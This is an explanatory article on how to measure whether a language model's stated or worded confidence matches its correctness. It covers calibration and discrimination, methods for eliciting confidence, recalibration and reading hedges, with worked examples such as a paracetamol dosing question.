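# Overconfidence in factual answers: measuring whether a language model's confidence matches its correctness

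## What overconfidence is and why it is scored apart from correctness

A language model is overconfident when it presents its answers as more likely to be right than they are. If it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence in each and gets 70 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To measure this, an evaluator has to record the model's confidence in each answer as well as whether the answer was right. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *ConfidenceBench* that standard tests of model knowledge still mostly count right answers and leave confidence out.

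### One question, four replies

A user might ask a model how much paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) a healthy adult can take in 24 hours. The usual limit is 4 grams, and a wrong answer could do harm. The model could reply in four ways.

| | Sure | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | "4 grams, certainly." The reader stays within the limit. | "4 grams, I think, but check." The reader loses a few minutes checking. |
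| **Wrong** | "8 grams, certainly." The reader may take a dangerous dose. | "8 grams, I think, but check." The reader probably checks and finds the mistake. |

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, gives one point to either reply in the table's top row and none to either reply in the bottom row. But the two wrong replies affect the person holding the packet very differently. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, a model that is wrong with low confidence may still be useful, while one that is wrong with high confidence can do active harm. A confident error is a wrong answer given with confidence above a level the evaluator chooses, such as 80%. That level also sets the border between the table's two columns. A model that hedged every answer would make no confident errors, but readers would then have to check all its right answers too.

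How confidently an answer is worded affects whether people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 96% of the time when it began "I am certain it's" and 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. When the engine never hedged, people's final answers agreed with it 80.9% of the time, and 63.9% of their answers were right. For another group, half of the engine's answers opened with words like "I'm not sure, but it seems". Agreement fell to 74.8%, and correct answers rose to 72.8%. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. In an exploratory analysis,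 they traced the gain to people following fewer of the engine's wrong answers.

That result has limits. An impersonal hedge ("It's not clear, but") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. People who saw no AI answers got 74.2% right, so hedging did little more than offset the accuracy people lost by seeing answers from such a poor source.

Readers also have few other defences. Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of what language models write, and people don't reliably learn better from experience. In the four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people had repeated conversations with an AI advisor and adjusted their reliance to its quality only when the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an advisor that had been wrong on every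 earlier question was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

Such feedback is often missing where the stakes are high. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, point out that physicians often never learn how a diagnosis turned out, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to see the result of an investment. Confident advice can also make the person who receives it more confident. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped saying "I don't know". Their answers were more often incorrect, and they reported higher confidence.

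Evaluating the model alone measures only part of the risk, because the risk also depends on how often people rely on its answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) defines overreliance risk as the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong multiplied by the share that people rely on. Reliance averaged about 65% across four languages, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese, so the same rate of confident errors would mislead more readers in Japanese than in French.

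### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence can fail a reader in two separate ways, through poor calibration or poor discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high the confidence is overall.

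A model can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A attaches 70% confidence to every answer. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence gives no indication of which 30 answers are wrong. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) use a constant confidence like this in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* to argue that calibration is not a sufficient test. Model B attaches 99% confidence to each right answer and 95% to each wrong one. Its discrimination is perfect, since rechecking only the answers below 97% would catch all 30 errors. Its calibration is very poor, because the answers at 95% are all wrong and its average confidence is about 98% against an accuracy of 70%.

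*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that users misinterpret a model's confidence score when it is poorly calibrated, and that the score is uninformative when it has no discrimination at all. The paper calls discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", a term from psychology. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) describe metacognition as the ability to recognise one's own successful thinking, and review ways to measure it by comparing a person's confidence with their accuracy, trial by trial. Applied to a model, "metacognitive sensitivity" need only mean that confidence tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

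Whether calibration or discrimination matters more depends on the use. A hospital that wants to send the riskiest tenth of a model's answers to a pharmacist only needs confidence scores that rank the answers correctly by risk. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) notes that researchers typically use measures of discrimination rather than calibration error for such ranking. A patient who reads "95%" and decides not to check needs answers marked 95% to be correct about 95% of the time. Calibration is also easier to repair afterwards. An engineer who knows how often Model B is correct when it reports 95% can convert that figure to something near zero, but no conversion of Model A's single value will reveal which answers are wrong.

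A good calibration result holds only for the set of questions that produced it. Matta and colleagues stress that a model may be well calibrated over a whole test and badly calibrated on parts of it. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to equal numbers of answers about geography and drug doses, and 95% of the geography answers are right but only 65% of the drug-dose answers are. Overall, 80% of these answers are right, so the model would look perfectly calibrated, but a patient asking about doses would see confidence that is 15 percentage points too high.

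### The three human forms of overconfidence

Psychologists measured overconfidence in people long before anyone measured it in models, and they found that the word covered several things. In 2008 Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separated three:

- Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did. A student believes she got five quiz questions right and got three.
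- Overplacement is an exaggerated belief that one is better than others. A student guesses that his score was the best in the class when half the class beat him.
- Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. When people give a range that they are 90% sure contains, say, the length of the Nile, such ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

Overestimating one's own score and overrating oneself relative to others do not rise and fall together. On hard tests, people overestimate their scores yet believe they did worse than others, and on easy tests both errors reverse. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so people's guesses stay too close to what they expected beforehand, especially their guesses about others.

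Evaluations of language models usually ask for a confidence level for each answer. In equivalent studies of people, Moore and Healy say, overestimation and overprecision are "one and the same", because being too sure of an answer also means overrating one's chance of having got it right. Measuring the two separately requires a different question, such as asking for an estimate of the total score and how certain that estimate is. Some research on models does ask about whole tests. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment in which people and chatbots predicted how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and guessing what a drawing showed, then estimated afterwards how well they had done. Measuring overplacement would require a comparison with other models or with people, which answer-by-answer confidence does not include. A finding of overconfidence in the usual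 kind of evaluation therefore means that the model's confidence in its own answers is too high, but does not show how the model would rank itself against others.

### The steps of an evaluation

Whatever the subject, an evaluation that scores confidence separately from correctness goes through much the same five steps.

1. **Question.** The evaluator chooses a set of questions, each with a reference answer: the answer that the benchmark holds to be true, also called the ground truth.
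2. **Answer.** The model answers or abstains, which means that it declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know".
3. **Confidence.** The evaluator obtains a confidence for the answer. The procedure for this is called elicitation, and the simplest one is to ask the model for a number or a phrase, its stated confidence.
4. **Correctness label.** A grader, which may be a rule, a person or another language model, marks the answer right or wrong. Substring matching, for instance, is a rule that accepts any answer in which the text of the reference answer appears.
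5. **Combined score.** The evaluator puts confidences and labels together. The plainest result is the overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy; expected calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC are more elaborate ones.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. The questions came from six sets, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. On multiple-choice questions, the prompt asked for a probability for every option. The option with the highest probability counted as the model's answer, and that probability as its confidence. The answer was labelled "right" if it matched the reference answer. Across all six sets, mean confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, a gap of nine percentage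 points.

That average combines very different results. In one of the sets, which the researchers built, a model guesses the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It then states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and official life tables supply the real chance. For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real chance 9.6%. Within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the real chance 92.0%. The same models were overconfident on the hard version and underconfident on the easy one. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect, and it means that the evaluator's choice of questions strongly affects whether a test finds overconfidence or underconfidence.

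Choosing hard questions is not a mistake, but each step also has room for real ones, and from the final score they can look like a fault of the model. The paracetamol question shows how:

- Some manufacturers print a lower daily limit of 3 grams. A model that gives this figure with 95% confidence commits a confident error if the benchmark's only reference answer is 4 grams.
- A length limit may cut off the reply before the model gets to its answer.
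- The evaluator may ask for confidence from 0 to 100, receive "0.95", and record less than 1%.
- The model may write "4,000 mg" while the grading rule looks for "4 grams", and a correct answer gets the label "wrong".
- The evaluator may leave out replies that are awkward to score, and so change which questions count.

The last of these is as much a judgement call as a mistake, and careful researchers have to make it too. Michael and colleagues dropped replies that their software could not read, as well as 54 in which a model said something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure". They then kept only the questions that every model had answered in usable form. The 54 hedged replies hardly matter among tens of thousands, but the set of logic puzzles shrank from 230 to 86. It seems plausible that the lost puzzles were harder than the rest, though the counts alone are not enough to tell. If they were,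 the models look more accurate on the remaining 86 than they would have on all 230.

Grading mistakes can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every question and 90% of its answers are right. If the grader wrongly rejects one in ten of the right answers, measured accuracy drops to 81% and the model appears overconfident by nine points, which is the gap Michael and colleagues found. Their result is fairly safe from this objection because most of their questions were multiple choice, which a computer can grade by matching letters. The objection still applies to questions that call for free-text answers.

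## Asking a model for a confidence number

A chat model's reply doesn't normally include a probability, so the evaluator needs a way to get one. Michael and colleagues asked for the probability of each option in a multiple-choice question, and there are at least six other procedures. The same model can look very overconfident under one procedure and only mildly overconfident under another, even when its answers barely change.

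### Seven elicitation methods

| Method | Sample prompt | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | "How much paracetamol can a healthy adult take in 24 hours? Give a short answer, then your confidence from 0 to 1." | The text of one reply |
| Number in a second call | "Here is a question and a proposed answer, 4 grams. How likely is the answer to be correct, from 0 to 1?" | The text of two replies |
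| Several candidates | "Give your three most likely answers with a probability for each. The probabilities must add up to 1." | The text of one reply |
| Every option | "A: 2 grams. B: 4 grams. C: 6 grams. D: 8 grams. Give the probability that each is correct." | The text of one reply, and a multiple-choice question |
| Confidence before answering | "Read these ten questions without answering them. How many could you answer correctly?" | The text of two separate replies |
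| Agreement among samples | The question alone, sent ten times | The text of ten replies |
| Token probabilities | The question alone, sent once | The probability of each piece of text in the reply |

Asking for the confidence number along with the answer takes the least compute. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) use this method as the default in *BAS*, a comparison of twelve models. The evaluator can instead send the answer back in a second call and ask the model to assess it. This takes more compute, but the model can treat the answer as something to check.

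When the prompt asks for several candidate answers, each with a probability, the evaluator keeps the most probable answer and uses its probability as the confidence. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so giving one answer 95% leaves only 5% for all the others. When a model rates answers one at a time, the total can exceed 100%. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added up the confidences that Qwen3-14B, an open reasoning model, gave to mutually exclusive answers to the same question. The total was above 200% on a third of the questions.

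Confidence can also be estimated without asking the model for it, by sampling several answers and measuring how often they agree. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Google's PaLM, a model now long out of date. PaLM answered each question once with randomness switched off, then ten more times with some randomness. The confidence was the share of the ten that matched the original answer, so seven matches meant 70%. On the trivia set TriviaQA, this method had an expected calibration error (the average distance between confidence and accuracy) of 5 percentage points, compared with about 20 each for token probabilities and for a prompt that had PaLM judge its own answer. On another set, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than agreement did.

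Measuring confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agree has two weaknesses. The matching rule may treat "4 grams" and "4,000 mg" as different answers, which makes the model look less sure than it is. The method also assigns 100% confidence to a misconception if the model repeats it in all ten answers.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. If "4" has a probability of 0.9 and "grams" then has 0.8, the answer "4 grams" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This number depends on wording, because the probability of the same answer is split among "4 grams", "4 g" and "4,000 mg". Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter.

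Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, create another difficulty. As Kumaran (2026) explains in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, their uncertainty is spread over the whole chain, and the final token reflects only a little of it. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, Xi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.64 for answer-token probabilities and 0.83 for stated confidence. (AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.)

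The choice of method often depends on how much access researchers have to the model. Methods that use only text work on any public model, although repeated sampling multiplies the compute needed. Token probabilities are available only if the provider releases them. Kumaran obtained them for some closed models, including GPT-4o, but notes that for many widely used models stated confidence is the only measure available. Reading a model's internal activations requires its weights, which providers of closed models don't release.

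### The same questions under four prompts

Wu and colleagues tested four elicitation methods on five models from 2024 and 2025, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that are hard for models. The table gives each model's Behavioral Alignment Score, which rewards confidence in right answers and penalises confidence in wrong ones. The penalty grows ever more steeply as confidence nears 100%. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

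| Model | Number with the answer | Second call | Three candidates | Three candidates, then second call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | -3.86 | -0.94 | -0.42 | -0.91 |
| GPT-oss-120B | -0.66 | -0.61 | -0.22 | -0.31 |
| Grok-3 Mini | -0.86 | -0.92 | -0.50 | -0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | -2.97 | -2.05 | -0.25 | -0.54 |
| Phi-4 | -3.63 | -3.60 | -0.61 | -2.23 |

Asking for three candidates gave the best score for every model. Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from -2.97 to -0.25, while its accuracy hardly changed. A second call raised GPT-4o-mini's score a lot, had almost no effect on Phi-4's and slightly lowered Grok-3 Mini's. Adding a second call to the three-candidate prompt lowered every model's score.

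Much of Llama's gain comes from how the score is calculated. A wrong answer loses about 8.2 points at 100% confidence but only about 0.8 at 80%, so a model can gain a lot just by no longer writing "100%" beside its mistakes. Wu and colleagues also report that a measure of how well confidence ranks the answers stayed largely unchanged across the four methods. The three-candidate prompt therefore lowered the confidence numbers without making them much more useful for identifying wrong answers. The numbers were also still too high, since a model that gave zero confidence to every answer would score 0, which is better than any score in the table.

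### Confidence before answering

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) examined whether answering questions inflates a model's confidence. Their method, answer-free confidence estimation, uses two separate prompts. In one, the model is given ten questions and only estimates how many it can answer correctly, from 0 to 10. In the other, it answers them. The fairest comparison is with their quiz-style prompt, in which the model answers ten questions and then estimates how many it got right.

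On 100 SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o got 36% right under both prompts. It estimated 78% after answering and 25% when it only read the questions. The calibration error fell from 42 points to 6.

The method can also push confidence too low. On college biology questions, Llama 3 70B got about 90% right under both prompts, but its calibration error rose from 5 points with the quiz to 17 without it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may cause underconfidence on easier tasks. They don't know why separating the two steps has the effect it does. All three of their main models date from 2024, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

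An estimate that 6 out of 10 answers are correct doesn't show which four to check, so this method can measure overconfidence across a test but can't help a reader judge any one answer.

### Personas and answer options

Xu and colleagues used the same ten-question format to test how personas affect confidence. In one experiment, the model answered the questions as an expert in the subject, a layman or a randomly chosen person. A separate prompt described someone called "A", for example as an expert or a layman, and asked how many questions A could answer. Estimates were higher for experts and lower for laymen, while the accuracy of the role-played answers stayed much the same. Because the confidence prompt asked about another person's ability, the result is better evidence of the models' stereotypes of experts than of their confidence in their own answers.

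Another experiment did ask the model for its own estimate, in prompts that assigned it a race, gender and age group. Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet gave lower estimates in female roles than in male ones, again with little change in accuracy. GPT-4o's estimates were nearly uniform. The paper contradicts itself on race. Its introduction describes the Asian persona as more confident than the others, but its conclusion lists it among the personas that made most models underconfident.

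Giving a model a persona doesn't necessarily change how useful its confidence number is. In one check in *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) told GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as it did without the persona.

Giving the model answer options has a much larger effect on the calibration result. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine models on three sets of factual questions. Each model got every question twice, once without options and once with the correct answer listed alongside three plausible wrong ones. The model gave its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100 in the same reply.

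| Model and question set | Accuracy, free answer | Accuracy, four options | Calibration error, free answer | Calibration error, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 35% | 73% | 45 points | 4 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, SimpleQA | 8% | 47% | 75 points | 32 points |
| GPT-4o, TriviaQA | 90% | 96% | 7 points | 8 points |

Giving GPT-4o answer options on SimpleQA raised its accuracy by 38 points and cut its calibration error by 41. If the model was overconfident at nearly every level, its average confidence must have been close to 80% with a free answer and somewhere in the 70s with options. GPT-4o-mini's would have been about 83% and 79%. Confidence therefore seems to have barely changed, and most of the improvement in calibration probably came from higher accuracy. Chhikara instead presents the options as a way to reduce overconfidence, by analogy with people who become less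 sure once they consider alternatives. Some of the accuracy gain is luck, since blind guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time.

A low calibration error on multiple-choice questions therefore may not hold when users type questions into a chat window. The prompt may also have influenced the numbers, because it contained six worked examples with confidences from 25 to 91, and a model may copy the range in its examples.

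### Bunched, misplaced and missing numbers

Models asked for their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 use few of the available values, so their replies are less precise than they look. Dai and Wang tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, on 42% of questions, and was right on 85% of those.

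Bunching makes some results fragile. Changing the cutoff for confident errors from "95% or more" to "more than 95%" would exclude 42% of GPT-5.2's answers. Calibration error is also fragile because it is calculated by grouping answers by confidence, and most groups will be nearly empty.

Asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 helps a little. Dai and Wang measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, adjusted for question difficulty, with a score of 1 meaning that confidence uses all the available information. On the shorter scale, GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79. Raising the bottom of the 0 to 100 scale to 60 lowered GPT-5.2's score to 0.69, because the models' ratings still clustered near the top and had less room to differ.

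Odd scales also produce replies outside the permitted range. When the prompt asked for a number from 3 to 38, 9% of replies from GPT-5.2 and 21% from the small model Qwen3-30B fell well outside that range. No replies did so on the ordinary 0–100 scale.

Models sometimes give no usable confidence number. Xi and colleagues could extract a stated confidence from 98% of Qwen3-14B's replies on TriviaQA, but from only 72% on NQ-open, a set built from real search queries. They calculated their results only from replies with a stated confidence, so the 44-point calibration error they report for NQ-open leaves out more than a quarter of the replies. An evaluator could instead ask again, which gives the model a second chance, or fill in a value such as 50%, which the model never stated. Any of these methods can be reasonable, but readers need to know which one the evaluator chose and how many replies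 it affected.

### Raw numbers and recalibrated ones

An evaluator can correct a model's confidences by fitting a conversion rule on a validation set, a set of questions whose answers have both confidences and correctness labels. The evaluator then applies the rule to new questions. The two usual rules are Platt scaling and isotonic regression.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve. It converts a raw confidence *s* into

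p = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

where *a* sets how steep the curve is and *b* shifts it left or right. The evaluator chooses the two values that make the converted probabilities fit the correctness labels best.

Isotonic regression assumes only that higher raw confidence should never convert to a lower probability. Among all rules that satisfy this, it picks the one with the smallest total squared difference between the converted probabilities and the labels (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Suppose a model gives 100 validation answers at each of three confidence levels, and 30 are right at 90%, 20 at 95% and 40 at 100%. The answers at 95% are right less often than those at 90%, so the method pools the two levels, which gives 50 right out of 200. Both levels then convert to 25%, and 100% converts to 40%.

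Wu and colleagues used isotonic regression to cut Llama 3.3 70B's calibration error on SimpleQA from 68 points to 1.5, and GPT-4o-mini's from 89 to 3.6. The correction doesn't need much data. For GPT-oss-120B, using 50 validation questions left an error of 6.3 points, about the same as using 1,000, though using 10 left an error of 24 points.

But a recalibrated score describes the model and the conversion rule together, and it can hide three things about the model.

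In the example above, no converted confidence is higher than 40%, so an evaluator who counts wrong answers with a converted confidence above 80% would find none. But the user still sees "100%" beside answers that are mostly wrong.

Recalibration raised Llama's Behavioral Alignment Score from -2.97 to 0.02. But Llama got about 19% of SimpleQA right, and by the same formula, a confidence of 19% on every answer would also score about 0.02. None of the other four models did clearly better than it would have by using its own overall accuracy as its confidence on every answer. The recalibrated confidence matched accuracy on average but, by this score, was no more useful than knowing how often the model is right.

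A correction fitted to one set of questions can work much less well on others. Xi and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on TriviaQA, where Qwen3-14B got 73% right, and the calibration error there fell from 18 points to about 1. When they applied the same rule to three other factual sets, where the model averaged 26% correct, the error fell from 54 points to 27, which is still very poor. Platt scaling did slightly worse, at 29. AUROC stayed at about 0.71 throughout, because neither method can move a wrong answer below a right one that began with lower confidence.

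Whether to score a model's raw confidence or a converted number depends on who will use it. For a chatbot whose users read the confidence directly, the raw number should be scored. A company that converts every confidence before acting on it should test the converted numbers on questions like those it expects to receive. A general comparison of models should at least report the raw result, because converted results also depend on the conversion method.

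### Whether the number is only more text

One objection is that a model produces "95%" the same way it produces any other text, so the number may just imitate how people talk about being sure. The bunching at 90, 95 and 100 and the effect of personas are both consistent with this.

In Dai and Wang's tests, the number tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which suggests it isn't only imitation. AUROCs ranged from 0.74 for Qwen3-30B to 0.88 for GPT-5.2. Kumaran found a weaker relation across eight models and four question sets, some of them very hard, with AUROCs from 0.51, which is practically chance, to 0.77. How well the number separates right answers from wrong ones therefore varies greatly with the model and the questions.

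Kumaran also found that a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would later withhold its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by 0.16 in AUROC on average. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence in a separate step. Later it received its answer again and either showed it to a fictitious user or replied "I don't know". Part of the AUROC gap could arise mechanically, if the model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level.

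To test this, Kumaran used four models without reasoning and removed everything that token probabilities could account for from their stated confidence. The remainder still predicted whether a model would answer or abstain (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether its answer was correct (0.49). *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result in four models. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than calibrated token probabilities did, but it helped to predict abstention independently of them.

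Evidence from inside a model makes it less likely that its stated confidence is pure imitation. Kumaran recorded the activations of Google's Gemma 4 just after it answered, before any mention of abstaining. From these, a simple classifier predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Shifting the activations along a direction linked to stated confidence changed how often the model abstained. The confidence number therefore seems to reflect a real internal state, but one closer to the model's tendency to stick with its answer than to an estimate of whether the answer is right.

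A model's activations can contain usable signs that an answer is doubtful even when the model states 95% confidence in it. Xi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict correctness from the activations of two open reasoning models just before they gave an answer. Across four question sets, the classifier's calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the models' stated confidence. But the classifier could also be overconfident. In a multiple-choice test, it gave an average confidence of 67% to wrong answers that Qwen3-14B chose regardless of how the options were ordered.

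## Reading confidence from the wording of an answer

People who ask a chatbot about a medicine rarely ask for its confidence as a percentage. They judge from the wording how far to trust the answer. To measure the confidence that users see, an evaluator therefore has to convert the wording into a number. The usual tools are a list of phrases, a classifier trained on rated examples, and an LLM judge, which is another language model that rates how sure the text sounds.

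### A phrase list applied to one medical reply

To use a phrase list, the evaluator collects words such as "probably" and "might", gives each a value, and has a program search every reply for them. Suppose a model answers the question about the daily limit for paracetamol with this wrong reply:

An answer can hedge some claims and state others flatly, so its confidence should be read claim by claim. Consider this incorrect answer about the maximum adult dose of paracetamol: "The maximum is 8 grams in 24 hours. Paracetamol may cause nausea, and food will probably help with that. Consult a doctor if you have any concerns." The usual adult maximum is 4 grams, but the answer states the false figure without a hedge. The words "may" and "probably" apply only to the claims about nausea and food, and the advice to consult a doctor doesn't express doubt about the dose. Counting hedges across the whole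 answer would therefore understate the confidence of the dose claim.

An invented but typical list finds three phrases.

| Phrase | Value on the list | What the phrase is about |
|---|---|---|
| "may" | 50% | A side effect that some people get |
| "probably" | 69% | Whether food helps |
| "consult a doctor" | 40% | General safety advice |

The average is 53%, so an evaluator who counts an error as confident only above 80% would not count this one, even though the reply gives a dangerous dose without expressing any doubt.

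Cautious wording in an answer about a drug's dose can be unrelated to the model's confidence in that dose. A model can add "consult a doctor" to every medical reply, however sure it is. "May" can describe the drug's effects, as in "this drug may cause drowsiness", and a pharmacist with no doubts would use the same word. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) separates belief phrases, such as "unlikely", from frequency phrases, such as "rare". That distinction helps with some words, but "may" can be either, and only the surrounding sentence shows which. "Probably" does express doubt, but the doubt may concern another part of the answer, such as whether to take the drug with food.

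Without those three matches, the dose has no confidence marker, so the evaluator has to choose a default score. The reply counts as a confident error if the default is 100%, but not if it is 50%. The choice matters most for models that rarely hedge. If a model never hedges and gets 40% of its answers right, the same replies produce an overconfidence gap of 60 points with a default of 100% and 35 points with a default of 75%.

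A high default is reasonable for answers with no confidence marker, since people usually state plainly what they are sure of. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had models write sentences at several levels of confidence. Most of the high-confidence examples they print have no marker.

Some researchers use a language model instead of a search program to pick out the phrases. The prompt in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) is limited to expressions of confidence in the answer and excludes phrases that mention dates, knowledge bases or historical records. A model given this prompt would probably skip "consult a doctor". But the prompt takes one sentence at a time, so the evaluator first has to find the sentence in a longer reply that contains the answer.

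### From phrases to probabilities

The values on a phrase list normally come from surveys. In Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, 94 people read sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and gave the probability they thought the speaker had in mind. The survey covered 14 phrases and used statements that participants could not check, so that their own knowledge would not affect the numbers.

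*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) uses a list that equates "almost certain" with 92% confidence, "highly likely" with 87%, "we believe" with 75%, "likely" with 71%, "about even" with 51% and "unlikely" with 21%.

Such averages hide a lot of disagreement. "Likely" is one of the more consistently interpreted words. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, report that people's readings of it overlap enough for standard scales in medicine and intelligence work. Readings of "possible" vary much more, with some people putting it near zero and others near 50%. Tao and colleagues consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

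In their own survey, online workers gave 50,000 confidence ratings to 10,000 sentences written by models. The researchers used the ratings from workers who had followed the instructions to set an acceptable range for each level of confidence, one standard deviation either side of the mean. Only 12,762 ratings, about a quarter, fell inside these ranges, and only 1,622 sentences kept at least three ratings. Some of the rejected ratings were clearly careless, such as 100% for a refusal to answer, but others may have come from people who read the phrase differently. The filter removes both kinds, so the remaining averages suggest more agreement than there is among real readers.

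Language models interpret words for probability much as people do, but tend to assign them somewhat higher numbers. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 words or phrases expresses. The models put them in the same order as a human benchmark that pools 20 studies. Their estimates were close to the human ones for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but tended to be higher for the rest. "Possible" averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people.

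The shift matters when one model rates another's answers. Suppose a model calls an answer "possible" 100 times and is right 40 times. It is underconfident by 3 points on the human scale but overconfident by 11 on the models' scale. However, Petridis and colleagues tested words in isolation, and the sentence around a word could change how a model reads it.

If a list of words and their probabilities leaves out a word, an evaluator can't work out its value by subtracting the opposite word's value from 100%. In the human benchmark, the averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%.

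### Classifiers and LLM judges

A classifier uses the whole sentence instead of matching single phrases. Tao and colleagues trained a small language model to convert a sentence into a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained one version on human ratings and another on sentences that large models had written at five set levels of confidence, then compared both with GPT-5 on the 1,622 sentences that passed their filter. The typical error below is the square root of the mean squared error they report, and the time and cost are their estimates for scoring the SimpleQA question set.

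| Method | Typical error | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, human ratings | 7 points | 1.3 seconds | Near zero |
| Classifier, model-written sentences | 9 points | 1.3 seconds | Near zero |
| GPT-5, direct prompt | 14 points | 678 seconds | $0.53 |
| GPT-5, prompt from earlier research | 17 points | 638 seconds | $3.12 |

The better classifier had an advantage because the same pool of workers supplied its training data and the test ratings. The test sentences were short answers to factual questions, and only 64 of them were in the high-confidence group. It is unknown how well the classifier would handle a medical reply with several claims and a disclaimer.

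Tao and colleagues then used the classifier to score models' answers on SimpleQA under two prompts. One only asked the question, and the other also told the model to hedge when uncertain. With the extra instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error fell from 54 points to 20, and its AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.82. GPT-5 barely changed. Its calibration error stayed at 47 points, and its AUROC went from 0.50 to 0.53. The calibration figures leave out refusals, while AUROC counts them as zero confidence. A model whose wording seems uninformative may therefore only need a different prompt. But most users don't add such an instruction, so the plain prompt better reflects what they see.

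An LLM can judge how assertive a text is from a prompt alone, without training. Gani and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a description of assertive language and a set of rated examples, and asked it to score assertiveness from 0 to 1. The correlation between its scores and human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.88 for 300 short factual answers with a hedge inserted, but 0.63 for 759 longer texts. Medical replies are usually more like the longer texts. The lower correlation may partly reflect disagreement among the people who rated those texts.

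The choice of judge and the number of texts it scores at once also matter. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a correlation of 0.44 on the short answers when it scored them one at a time and 0.83 when it scored them 20 at a time.

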